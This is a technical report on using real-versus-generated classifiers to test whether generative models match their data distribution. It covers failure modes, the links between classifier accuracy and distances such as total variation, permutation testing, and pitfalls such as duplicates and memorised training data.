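# Using a classifier to test whether a generative model has learned its data distribution

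## Generative models, distributions and covariate shift

A generative model learns from a collection of examples and then produces new samples meant to follow the same distribution. Image generators and large language models are familiar examples, and physicists use generative models to imitate particle detectors. If such a model had learned its distribution perfectly, no classifier could tell its samples from fresh real data. Researchers can therefore test a generative model by training a classifier to tell the two apart, measuring how well it does on new samples, and treating the result as evidence about the gap between the model's output and the real data.

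Two kinds of generative model come up most often in this work. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing neural networks, a generator that turns random noise into samples and a discriminator that learns to separate those samples from real ones. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to real data, so that it can turn pure noise into a new sample. Much of the early research on classifier tests concerns GANs, but Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review for physicists, now rank diffusion models and their close relatives as the state of the art for producing samples.

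### Learning a distribution

A distribution assigns a probability to every kind of sample. If one photograph in fifty in a collection shows snow, a model that has learned the collection's distribution will produce snow in about one image in fifty, with the right mix of blizzards, ski slopes and slush. It will also get every other proportion right. A single image cannot show whether the model does this, because a model that never produces snow could still make every image convincing.

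It is easy to confuse learning the data distribution with making pleasing pictures, and *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes how the field did so. In its account, researchers used to score generative models by likelihood and looked at samples mainly as a check. When likelihood estimates proved unreliable for the newer models, the look of the samples became the only measure left, and researchers gradually came to aim for pleasing pictures instead.

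Likelihood is the probability density that a model assigns to a given sample. A model that assigns high density to real data it was not trained on has, in one clear sense, learned something about where real data lie. Likelihood is easy to compute for some models. Autoregressive models, for example, generate a sample piece by piece, so its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each piece given the earlier ones. GANs do not allow such a calculation. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) calls such models implicit because they specify a procedure for generating data but no formula for its density. To recover the density at one image, one would have to find the region of noise inputs that the generator maps to values at or below that image's at every pixel, integrate over that region, and then differentiate the result with respect to every pixel.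 When the generator is a deep network, nobody can determine that region. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the density may not exist at all.

Diffusion models have an exact expression for the likelihood, but evaluating it requires integrating along a sample's entire path between data and noise, which Diefenbacher and colleagues consider intractable in practice. Researchers usually use a bound or an approximation instead.

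Even when likelihoods can be computed, they can rank two models but can't show how far either is from perfect. Average log-likelihood on test data measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and generated distributions only up to a constant, the entropy of the real data, which is unknown for photographs. A better likelihood also doesn't always mean better visual quality. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihoods often score slightly worse on FID, a statistic that compares real and generated images by their features inside a pretrained network.

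Nearly every generative model can produce as many samples as we like, and we have a finite set of examples from the real distribution. Comparing the two sets is therefore the one method that works for almost every model.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift, a term statisticians used well before GANs existed, describes one kind of mismatch between two datasets. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation of labels to inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Here X is an input, such as an image, and Y is its label, such as "kitchen". Amos Storkey gives a medical example in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In his example, X is a person's recent smoking habits and Y is whether that person develops lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk at any particular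 level of smoking.

*A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry, 2018) applied the idea of covariate shift to generative models. If P is the real distribution and Q is the model's, covariate shift means that P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X) but P(X) ≠ Q(X). For example, a model trained on equal numbers of bedrooms and kitchens might produce nine bedrooms for every kitchen. Checking labels image by image would not reveal this error, because each image would still clearly show the room it was labeled as. Santurkar and colleagues did check the labels in their own experiments, and a classifier trained on real images mostly agreed with the intended ones.

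Covariate shift can be confused with label shift, in which the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. *MAGDiff* (2023), a paper on detecting changes in the data that reach a classifier, contrasts the two. The lopsided mix of bedrooms and kitchens could be an example of both, since a picture of a kitchen determines its label. But if the model produced the right number of kitchens, all of them spotless and modern, the label proportions would be correct and there would be only covariate shift, which counting labels would not detect.

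Generative models are often trained on unlabelled data, such as photographs. Their samples then have no labels either, so the condition on P(Y|X) does not apply and the only question is whether P(X) and Q(X) differ. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) also tests whether two input distributions are equal, but it focuses on shifts that damage a deployed classifier's predictions. For a generative model that is supposed to reproduce its data distribution, any difference is an error, even if it causes no harm downstream.

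### Four ways to fail

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model never produces a certain kind of sample, or produces it far too rarely. GANs are especially prone to it. Suppose 6% of the faces in a training set wear glasses, but the model never generates a face with glasses. Each face it generates may still be flawless. Finding no glasses in twenty generated faces is only weak evidence of the problem, because a set of twenty faces from a perfect model would also have none about 29% of the time.

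Tails that are too thin are a subtler fault. Suppose a model of men's heights gets the average right but has a standard deviation of 5 cm instead of the true 7 cm. Every height it produces is believable, and its output includes short, middling and tall men. But only about one in 200 of its heights is more than 14 cm from the average, compared with about one in 22 in reality. Santurkar and colleagues call this loss of variety at the edges of the distribution "boundary distortion". They found it even in a toy case, where a GAN trained on a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions produced samples with much less spread in some directions than in others.

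In the third failure, the model adds something that real data never contain. For example, a generator might leave a faint grid, too weak for the eye to see, in every image. A classifier could then pick out every generated image by its grid, even if the mix of scenes were exactly right and the variety complete. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) warns that, in classifier tests generally, visual artefacts may make the real and generated sets too easy to separate. Such an artefact also makes the definition of covariate shift hard to apply. If no real image has the grid, real data don't determine P(Y|X) for images that do, so there is nothing to compare the model's labels with.

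Finally, a model can copy its training data. A program could, for example, store a million training photographs and return one at random. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), by Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, uses a lookup table like this to show that convincing samples don't prove a good likelihood. The samples look real because they are real photographs, but unseen photographs get a very poor score. In principle, the program's distribution is almost as different from the real one as it could be, since it puts all its probability on a million exact images. In practice, this is very hard to detect from samples. The stored photographs were themselves fair draws from the real distribution, so a thousand of them look just like a thousand new ones unless a photograph appears twice, and the chance of any repeat is only about 40%. Santurkar and colleagues concede that a GAN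 that had memorised its training set could do well on their tests. They thought this unlikely for the GANs of the time, partly because generated images differed clearly from their nearest matches in the training data.

### Testing with a classifier

A binary classifier assigns a sample to one of two classes, usually by computing a score between 0 and 1. In this report, a real-versus-generated classifier is a binary classifier trained on both real and generated samples to predict which kind each one is, in order to compare a generative model with real data. A content classifier predicts what a sample shows, such as a bedroom or a kitchen.

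The classifier's performance is meaningful only on held-out data, meaning data used to train neither the generative model nor the classifier. A flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, so if it is tested on them, it can separate two samples from the same distribution. And if the real images in the comparison are the ones the generative model was trained on, the photograph-copying program above will pass perfectly. A careful test therefore splits the real images into three sets, one for training the generative model, one for training the classifier, and one for computing the final score.

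*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a hypothesis test for judging that score, called the classifier two-sample test (C2ST). The null hypothesis is that the real and generated samples come from the same distribution, P = Q. If it is true, the classifier can only guess, and with equal numbers of real and generated samples its held-out accuracy should be close to one half. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the accuracy is far enough above one half.

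The accuracy a classifier must exceed before the tester reports a difference depends on which mistake the tester more wants to avoid. The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability that a test reports a difference when there is none. The tester chooses it in advance, commonly at 5%. With 1,000 held-out samples, pure guessing reaches an accuracy above roughly 52.6% about 5% of the time, so the threshold would be 52.6%.

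Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. It can't be set directly, because it depends on the size of the difference, the number of samples and how good the classifier is. Suppose a classifier has learned a slight but real difference that gives it 53% accuracy in the long run. The test will detect the difference only about 60% of the time with 1,000 held-out samples, but almost certainly with 10,000. So when a test finds no difference, the model may be good or the test may have had too little power.

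### A short history

Friedman introduced the method before GANs existed, in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*, which he presented to a conference of physicists and statisticians in September 2003. Standard tests for comparing two samples work well when each observation is a single measurement, but they lose power when it consists of many, because any finite sample is then thinly scattered. Friedman proposed using a classifier to reduce each observation to one score and running a standard test on the scores. According to *Machine learning and multivariate goodness of fit* (2016), most nuclear and particle physicists used classifiers routinely but still seemed unaware that they could be used this way. By then, GANs had built the same comparison into training, with the discriminator as the classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab revived the test at the International Conference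 on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2017, with held-out accuracy as the statistic, and proposed it for judging GANs. A year later, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Santurkar and colleagues treated lost diversity as covariate shift and used content classifiers to measure it. In physics, Diefenbacher and colleagues now describe training a classifier on real and generated samples as an increasingly popular way to validate a model.

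## What a real-versus-generated classifier measures

A classifier test gives a score, such as 55% accuracy. To interpret it, we need to know how well the best possible classifier would do, because that depends only on the real and generated distributions, not on how well a network is trained.

### The best possible classifier

Mix equal numbers of real and generated samples and draw one at random. Let p(x) be the density of real data at a point x and q(x) the density of the model's samples there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sample found at x is real:

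C(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which introduced GANs, shows that the best discriminator against a fixed generator outputs C(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_model(x)) when it sees equal numbers of real and generated images. If an image is three times as likely under the real distribution as under the model's, C(x) is 0.75. The best classifier calls such images real and is wrong about a quarter of them.

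To be right as often as possible, a classifier should answer "real" wherever p exceeds q and "generated" everywhere else. Its accuracy is then half the integral of max(p, q). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, so max(p, q) = (p + q)/2 + |p − q|/2. The first term integrates to 1 and the second to the total variation distance (TV), which gives

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

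TV is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The difference is largest for the event that a sample falls where p exceeds q. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) lists two equivalent forms, half the integral of |p − q| and one minus the integral of min(p, q). The integral of min(p, q) is the area under both density curves. This area equals 1 − TV, and the best classifier's error rate is half of it.

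### AUC

Accuracy depends on the threshold the tester sets between "real" and "generated", but AUC doesn't. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random real sample above a random generated one, with ties counted as half. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) proves that no score has a higher AUC than the density ratio p(x)/q(x). C(x) puts samples in the same order as this ratio, so it also has the highest possible AUC.

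TV does not determine the best AUC, but it confines it to a range:

1/2 + TV/2 ≤ best AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Both limits come from the ROC curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of real samples that the classifier calls real against the share of generated samples that it calls real, and AUC is the area underneath. The gap between those shares is the difference in one event's probability under the two distributions, so it can't exceed TV, an inequality that *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) also uses to limit what an attacker can achieve. The curve therefore never rises above a line drawn TV above the diagonal, and the area under that line, with its height capped at 1, is the upper limit. The best classifier's curve touches the line and is concave, which gives the lower limit that Bansal and colleagues prove. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text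 Detection* (2023) states the upper limit as the exact AUC of the best detector, which is correct for some pairs of distributions but not in general.

### Log loss and the density ratio

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which is −log C(x) for each real sample and −log(1 − C(x)) for each generated one, where C(x) is the network's output. If the two kinds of sample are equally common and have densities p and q at x, the best output is the value of C(x) that maximises p log C(x) + q log(1 − C(x)). Setting the derivative to zero shows that a network that fully minimised its log loss would output p/(p + q).

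Goodfellow and colleagues put this optimal output back into the loss. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the result is

best average log loss = log 2 − JS(p, q)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of p and q from their even mixture (p + q)/2. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives its range as 0 to log 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A classifier that always answers "50% real" has a log loss of log 2, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much lower the best classifier's log loss is.

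The same classifier also yields the density ratio, since C(x)/(1 − C(x)) = p(x)/q(x). Physicists call this the likelihood ratio trick. It requires equal numbers of real and generated training samples, or a correction for the imbalance. If the training set holds twice as many generated samples as real ones, the computed ratio is half the true one. Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023), in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, tested the trick on two overlapping Gaussians whose true ratio they knew. With a million samples, the average of 100 networks trained on log loss was off by about 0.008. The largest errors came far from the bulk of the data, where the networks had to extrapolate, so the ratio may be less reliable for locating a model's faults there.

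### A model that drops one kind of image

Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a collection show beaches, and that a model trained on them never produces a beach but is otherwise perfect, with every other kind of scene in the right proportion to the rest. Its density is zero for beaches and p(x)/0.9 for everything else.

For a beach, C(x) is 1. For any other image it is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The best classifier therefore labels beaches "real" and everything else "generated". It labels all the generated images correctly but only 10% of the real ones, so its accuracy is 55%. This matches the formula. The two distributions differ most on the event "beach", which has probability 0.1 in the real distribution and 0 in the generated one, so TV is 0.1.

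The AUC is the probability that a random real image scores higher than a random generated one, counting ties as half. One time in ten, the real image is a beach and scores higher. Otherwise the two tie. The AUC is therefore 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, the lowest value in the range of 0.55 to 0.595 that a TV of 0.1 allows.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two, which contains 5% beaches. The real distribution's KL divergence from the mixture is 0.1 log 2 + 0.9 log(0.9/0.95), or about 0.021 nats. The model's is log(1/0.95), or about 0.051 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is their average, about 0.036 nats, which is around a twentieth of its maximum.

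A model can thus lose a tenth of its subject matter while the best classifier scores only five percentage points above chance. The classifier judges one image at a time, and nine in ten real images have almost nothing to distinguish them from generated ones. Accuracy is higher when the classifier judges images in batches. A batch of ten real photographs contains at least one beach about 65% of the time and a generated batch never does, so the best accuracy on batches of ten is about 83%.

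*PacGAN* (2017) built this idea into GAN training by giving the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated. It illustrates the benefit with a target distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1. One generator leaves out the bottom fifth of the range. Another covers the whole range but produces values in the lower half at 0.6 times the right rate and values in the upper half at 1.4 times. TV is 0.2 for both, so a classifier given single samples can reach 60% accuracy against either. In batches of ten, TV rises to 0.89 for the first generator but only 0.48 for the second.

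### A model that marks every image

The generator that gets the mix of scenes right but leaves a faint grid on every image has a distribution that doesn't overlap with the real one. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the best accuracy is 100%, the AUC is 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. A model that outputs random noise would get the same scores. Yet most people would prefer the generator with the grid to the model without beaches, and a filter that removed the grid would make it perfect.

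The grid would also hide any other fault. If this model stopped producing beaches as well, the best accuracy would still be 100%.

Two more cases help show what affects the numbers. In one, the model replaces its beaches with garbled images unlike any real photograph. In the other, the mix of images is right, but one image in ten has the grid.

| Fault | TV | Best accuracy | Best AUC | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) |
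|---|---|---|---|---|
| No beaches | 0.1 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.036 |
| Garbled images in place of beaches | 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 0.069 |
| Faint grid on one image in ten | 0.1 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.036 |
| Faint grid on every image | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.693 |

The model with no beaches has lost a whole subject, yet it gets the same result in every column as the model with an occasional grid that nobody can see. All four measures depend only on how often the density ratio takes each value, so they don't account for what the images show or what people want them for. Accuracy therefore measures how separable the two distributions are, not how serious the fault is.

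### What a trained classifier can prove

The best possible classifier for photographs is unknown, so in practice we use one that we have trained. It can't be more accurate than the best possible classifier, so a long-run accuracy of *a* proves that TV is at least 2*a* − 1. In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose using this bound to audit generated data. They note that the bound is lower than the true TV by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, meaning its error rate minus that of the best classifier. If a classifier recognises only half the beaches in the example above, its accuracy is 52.5%, which proves that TV is at least 0.05, while the true value is 0.1. Accuracy measured on finitely many held-out samples also has sampling error, so in practice the bound needs a margin.

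Rearranging the upper limit on AUC gives a similar guarantee that TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)), so an AUC of 0.55 means TV is at least 0.051.

Neither calculation can prove that TV is small, because a low score may only reflect a weak classifier. Sometimes a classifier is weak because it can't express the best rule. Recall the model of men's heights with the right average but a standard deviation of 5 cm instead of 7. The best classifier labels any height more than about 5.9 cm from the average as real, and it reaches 58.1% accuracy. A classifier that can make only one cut, labeling everyone above some height as real, reaches at most 54.0%, however much data it is trained on. Used directly as a score, height has an AUC of 0.5, because tall and short men are equally over-represented among the real samples. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem for Gaussian data by giving their classifier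 the squares and products of the measurements as extra inputs, which is enough to express the best rule.

### A distance for each family of classifiers

The one-cut classifier's result is still a correct measurement of something. Its 54.0% corresponds to a distance of 0.081, the largest gap between the two distributions over events of the form "taller than t". Statisticians know this as the Kolmogorov distance. It is an example of an integral probability metric (IPM), which takes a family F of test functions and reports the largest difference that any of them shows between the real average and the model's average:

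d(P, Q) = the largest value of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|, over all f in F

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the IPM is TV. A smaller family gives an equal or smaller distance. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, proved that an IPM is the negative of the lowest expected loss that a classifier restricted to F can achieve, under a suitable loss function. The type of classifier a tester uses therefore determines which distance the test measures.

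Some families of functions produce distances that depend on how different two samples are. The Wasserstein distance uses functions that can't change faster than their input does. It equals the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose we measure the difference between two images by the average change per pixel, and the faint grid alters no pixel by more than one grey level. Erasing the grid from every image then takes at most 1 unit of work. If each beach differs from every other kind of photograph by at least 50 levels, restoring the missing beaches takes at least 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, because a tenth of the probability has to move at least 50 levels. The model without beaches is therefore the worse of the two by Wasserstein distance, although it is far better by TV.

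Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that the "neural net distance" defined by the family of networks with a fixed number of parameters can be close to zero for distributions that are very far apart by standard measures. This distance is practical because a limited sample is enough to estimate it for every network in the family at once. The sample size only has to be somewhat larger than the number of parameters divided by the square of the desired precision. But this also means that networks in the family can barely distinguish a collection of real photographs of that size from the full distribution, so a program that only replayed the collection would pass.

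*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes a tradeoff in choosing the classifier family, which should be rich enough to tell any two distributions apart but small enough for results on a sample to hold in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a small distance may only mean that the family is too weak. A trained network can also fall short of the best classifier in its family, and then its score understates even the restricted distance.

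### Which distances a finite sample can reveal

Allowing every possible classifier does not avoid the problem on a finite sample, because the family then includes rules that memorise which photographs are real. Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that TV computed directly from samples in this way need not approach the true value, however large the samples.

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, asked which distances any method could recover. The harder of their two tasks is to estimate a model's distance from the real distribution to any desired precision, and the easier is to say which of two models is closer. Their evaluator has a finite sample of real data but knows the exact probabilities that each model assigns. Someone testing a GAN knows less, having only samples from it, so the impossibility results apply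 there too.

For tests that answer yes or no, how well a sample can estimate the distance depends on the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points that its tests can split into yes and no in every possible way. Rules of the form "real if taller than t" have a VC dimension of one, because no such rule can label the shorter of two men real and the taller one generated. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives the distance to any precision. If it is infinite, as it is for TV on an infinite domain, the evaluator can still rank models, but only to within a factor of three. For example, when one model has a TV of 0.1, the method may choose a model at 0.25 over it, but will reliably reject one at 0.35.

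*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to tests with graded answers between fixed limits. Every such distance either can be estimated to any precision or is good only for ranking to within a factor of three. The condition for the first case is that the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only splits with a clear margin, is finite at every margin. When there are only N possible samples, every bounded distance can be estimated to precision ε by drawing about N/ε² samples. That number is impractically large for images, since even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.

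No method can rank two models by KL divergence or the related Rényi divergences to within any fixed factor, even though ranking is the easier task. The proof uses two models that differ only in the probabilities they give to two rare outcomes, A and B. The first model gives A a probability of one in a million and makes B vastly rarer, and the second does the reverse. One of the two models is exactly right. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing either outcome, so the evaluator usually has to guess which model it is. Yet the wrong model's KL divergence can be as large as we like, because KL averages the logarithm of p/q, and that logarithm has no upper limit. Making the rarer outcome even rarer raises the divergence without making the wrong model any easier to detect.

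A bounded test is safe from this because, if its values lie between 0 and 1, an event with a probability of one in a million can shift its average by at most one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is similarly protected because neither density can be more than twice that of the even mixture. But Aiyer and colleagues leave open which divergences, beyond those they studied, a finite sample can rank. In the beach example, the KL divergence of the real distribution from the model's is infinite if the model drops beaches, and also infinite if it drops a kind of image that makes up one photograph in a billion. The best classifier's accuracy, however, is 55% in the first case and 50.00000005% in the second.

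## When a detected difference can be trusted

A classifier whose accuracy on held-out data is above one half may have found a real difference between the model's output and real data, but luck or a flaw in the data could produce the same result. The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) measures how likely an accuracy that high would be by chance if there were no difference. It does not detect flaws in the data, so whether the result can be trusted depends heavily on how the tester collects and splits the samples.

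### The five steps

Lopez-Paz and Oquab start from equal numbers of real and generated samples and proceed as follows:

1. Label every real sample 0 and every generated sample 1.
2. Shuffle the combined set and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a binary classifier on the training part.
4. Compute its accuracy on the test part.
5. Convert the accuracy into a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the chosen false alarm rate.

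If the null hypothesis is true, the number of correct predictions among n test samples follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n fair coin flips. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

Suppose a classifier gets 53% of 1,000 test samples right. If the model were perfect, the classifier's accuracy would have a mean of one half and a variance of 1/4,000, so its standard deviation would be about 1.6 percentage points. The result is about 1.9 standard deviations above one half, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. That is low enough to reject the null hypothesis at a 5% false-alarm rate, but not at 1%. The p-value means that a perfect model would produce an accuracy at least this high about 3% of the time, not that the model has a 3% chance of being perfect.

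Plain accuracy is misleading when the test set has unequal numbers of real and generated samples. With 9,000 generated and 1,000 real samples, a classifier that labels every sample as generated is 90% accurate, even though it can't tell the two apart. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) therefore average the accuracy on real samples with the accuracy on generated ones, which gives 50% here.

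### Calibration by permutation

The normal approximation isn't guaranteed to be accurate for small test sets. A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. If the two distributions are the same, every other way of assigning the labels "real" and "generated" was equally likely. The tester can shuffle the labels many times, recompute the accuracy each time, and count how often a shuffled score equals or beats the actual one. This works for any statistic, as Diefenbacher and colleagues point out, so it can also be used with AUC and log loss.

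A tester can shuffle the labels in two ways. In a half-permutation test, the tester trains the classifier once and shuffles only the labels of the test data. In a full-permutation test, the tester shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier after every shuffle. In an early version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) explain that half-permutation tests whether this particular classifier beats chance, while full permutation tests whether any classifier that beats chance can be learned from the data. They preferred full permutation but had no formal analysis to support it. In the 2021 version, Kim and colleagues showed that both tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. Full permutation may have more power, but it takes much more computation. Kim and colleagues used 200 shuffles in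 their simulations, which would mean training 200 extra networks.

Retraining after each shuffle also makes it valid to score a classifier on its own training data, as in Friedman's original method. Memorisation inflates the score, but it also inflates the scores of classifiers trained on shuffled labels, so the comparison remains fair. In Kim and colleagues' tests on 200-dimensional Gaussian data, held-out scoring had slightly more power than training-set scoring, although training-set scoring tended to do better in low dimensions. But accuracy on training data can't serve as a lower bound on total variation distance, because much of it comes from memorisation.

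The p-value from a permutation test is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the actual one, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. With 999 shuffles it can't fall below 0.001. Physicists face the same limit, because they often calibrate a test by running it repeatedly on pairs of samples that both come from the true distribution. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues calibrated a classifier-based test called the New Physics Learning Machine this way in *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (2025). One result had a z of 5.93, or a p-value of about 1.5 in a billion. Establishing that by repetition alone would take more than half a billion runs, so they fitted a chi-squared curve to the scores from a limited number of runs. The curve fitted well, but they had no clear explanation for why. Very small p-values usually depend on this kind of extrapolation.

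### What a valid rejection requires

Both the normal approximation and ordinary permutation assume that the samples are independent. Photographs often aren't, because people take several of the same scene. Suppose the real set contains 1,000 photographs in 500 near-identical pairs, and a perfect generator produces 1,000 images with no such pairs. After a random half-and-half split, about half of the real test images have a twin in the training set. A classifier could memorise the real training images, label any near-copy of them "real", and label everything else "generated". It would be right about half of the real test images and all of the generated ones, for an accuracy of about 75%, even though the generator is perfect.

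Shuffling the labels one image at a time would not reveal the mistake. Many near-duplicates would get opposite labels, so memorising them would be useless. The shuffled scores would then fall to about 50%, making the 75% look highly significant. The tester has to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split and shuffle their labels together. Duplicates also reduce the effective sample size. If the 1,000 test samples in the earlier example were really 500 near-identical pairs, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points instead of 1.6, and 53% accuracy would have a p-value of about 0.09.

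Repeats among independently generated images come from the model, so a classifier that relies on them has detected a real fault.

A GAN's own discriminator is the wrong classifier for this test. It has seen the GAN's training images many times, so if the tester scores it on those images, it may separate them from a perfect generator's output just by recognising them. Withheld images avoid this problem, but the generator was trained to fool this particular network. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also warn that the discriminator may have over-fitted to particular artefacts of the generator. A high score on withheld images would still be good evidence of a difference, but a score near one half would be little evidence that the distributions match. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend training a fresh discriminator on real images that were not used to train the GAN.

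Trying many classifiers, or one classifier with many random seeds, and reporting the best result raises the false alarm rate. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chance is lower when all 20 classifiers share a test set, because their scores are correlated, but it is still above 5%. Picking the training epoch with the best test accuracy also raises the false alarm rate.

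The simplest correction for trying several classifiers is to divide the false alarm rate by the number tried. With 20 classifiers, the p-value must be below 0.0025, which requires an accuracy of 54.4% on 1,000 test samples, so 53% is no longer significant. It is usually better to choose a classifier by cross-validation within the training part, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow without restriction, and to score only that classifier on the test part. A full-permutation test can also account for the selection if the tester trains all 20 classifiers after every shuffle and keeps the best score each time.

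Even a correct rejection shows only that the two sets of samples come from different distributions. To attribute the difference to the model, the tester also needs real samples from the distribution the model was meant to learn. Suppose a model was trained on pictures of European kitchens and the reference set contains kitchens from all over the world. A classifier will find a difference even if the model learned its training distribution perfectly. Differences in file compression or image size can also mislead the test, and so can differences in curation, such as removing blurred pictures from the training set but not from the reference set.

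A useful control is to run the whole procedure on two real samples that should share a distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab split machine learning papers on Bayesian inference into two groups and tested one against the other. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, their neural network test raised one false alarm in 500 trials. For a generative model, the natural control is to compare its training images with the reference images. If a classifier can separate those, the two sets differ in a way that the model did not cause.

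### Models that replay their training data

The reference images must also be new to the generative model, or copying will look like success.

Testing synthetic data against the same real data used to generate it can greatly inflate the results, as an example from tabular data shows. When a medical dataset has few cases of a rare complication, researchers often create synthetic ones by interpolating between real cases. The usual test finds the real case nearest to each synthetic one and checks whether that patient also had the complication. But the nearest case is often one of the two that produced the synthetic one. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, instead generated cases from half of the data and looked for nearest neighbours in the other half. On three clinical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 methods passed the usual test, but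 none passed the test with withheld data.

That check is not a C2ST, and failing it doesn't make a synthetic case unrealistic. Real cases with the complication also failed at similar rates, because many of them resemble patients without it. But copies of real cases scored perfectly on the usual check with the same data, so that check could not have revealed the problem. Hassanat and colleagues also audited a method from their own group that accepts a synthetic case only if it passes the usual check. Its error rate on that check was zero by construction, but when tested with withheld data, up to 88% of its cases were in regions where most patients don't have the complication.

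Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest running the classifier test twice, once with the generative model's training images as the real sample and once with withheld images. A model that has not overfitted should get similar scores. If the classifier's accuracy is 60% in both tests, the model has faults but shows no sign of copying. If the classifier does no better than chance against the training images but reaches 80% against the withheld ones, the model has probably learned its particular examples instead of the distribution behind them. As a rule of thumb, they prefer the smallest model whose score is equally low in both tests.

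This can still miss the photograph-copying program, which only replays its training set. If the program has stored 10,000 photographs, a classifier does best by memorising the generated images it sees in training and answering "generated" when one comes up again. After training on 1,000 generated images, it will have seen about 9.5% of the new ones before, so its accuracy in telling them from withheld photographs is about 55%. With 10,000 generated images its accuracy reaches 82%, and with 50,000 it is almost always right. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also note that a large enough generated sample would reveal memorisation through its repeats.

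The chance of detecting the replay depends on how many generated images the classifier trains on relative to the number stored. With 1,000 test samples and a 5% false alarm rate, the test has a 50% chance of detecting it when the classifier has trained on about one generated image for every 19 stored. That is about 530 images for a store of 10,000 and about 53,000 for a store of a million. The model will usually pass if the classifier trains on fewer images or can't recognise individual ones.

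### Rejection when samples are plentiful

A test can meet all of these conditions and still reject a model that is good enough for any practical purpose. No trained model matches its data distribution exactly, and with enough samples any reasonable test will detect the remaining error. Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that physicists should measure how large the discrepancies are and where they occur, rather than treat validation as a yes-or-no question.

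*An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in a simple case. The data follow a standard normal distribution, and the model is a normal distribution with its mean and standard deviation estimated from a training sample. The model has the right form, so its only error comes from the finite size of the training sample. It passed a likelihood-ratio test on small test sets but failed decisively once the test samples well outnumbered the training samples.

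With 10,000 training samples, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.01 standard deviations. The total variation distance is then about 0.004, and the best possible classifier is 50.2% accurate. A test based on accuracy would need about 170,000 test samples for an even chance of detecting this error.

More complex models can fail sooner. Cappelli and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a generative model with a computable density, on 500,000 samples from a four-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They then tested the same model against the true distribution with generated samples of different sizes:

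| Generated samples tested | Median z |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 |
| 20,000 | 3.70 |
| 40,000 | 5.93 |

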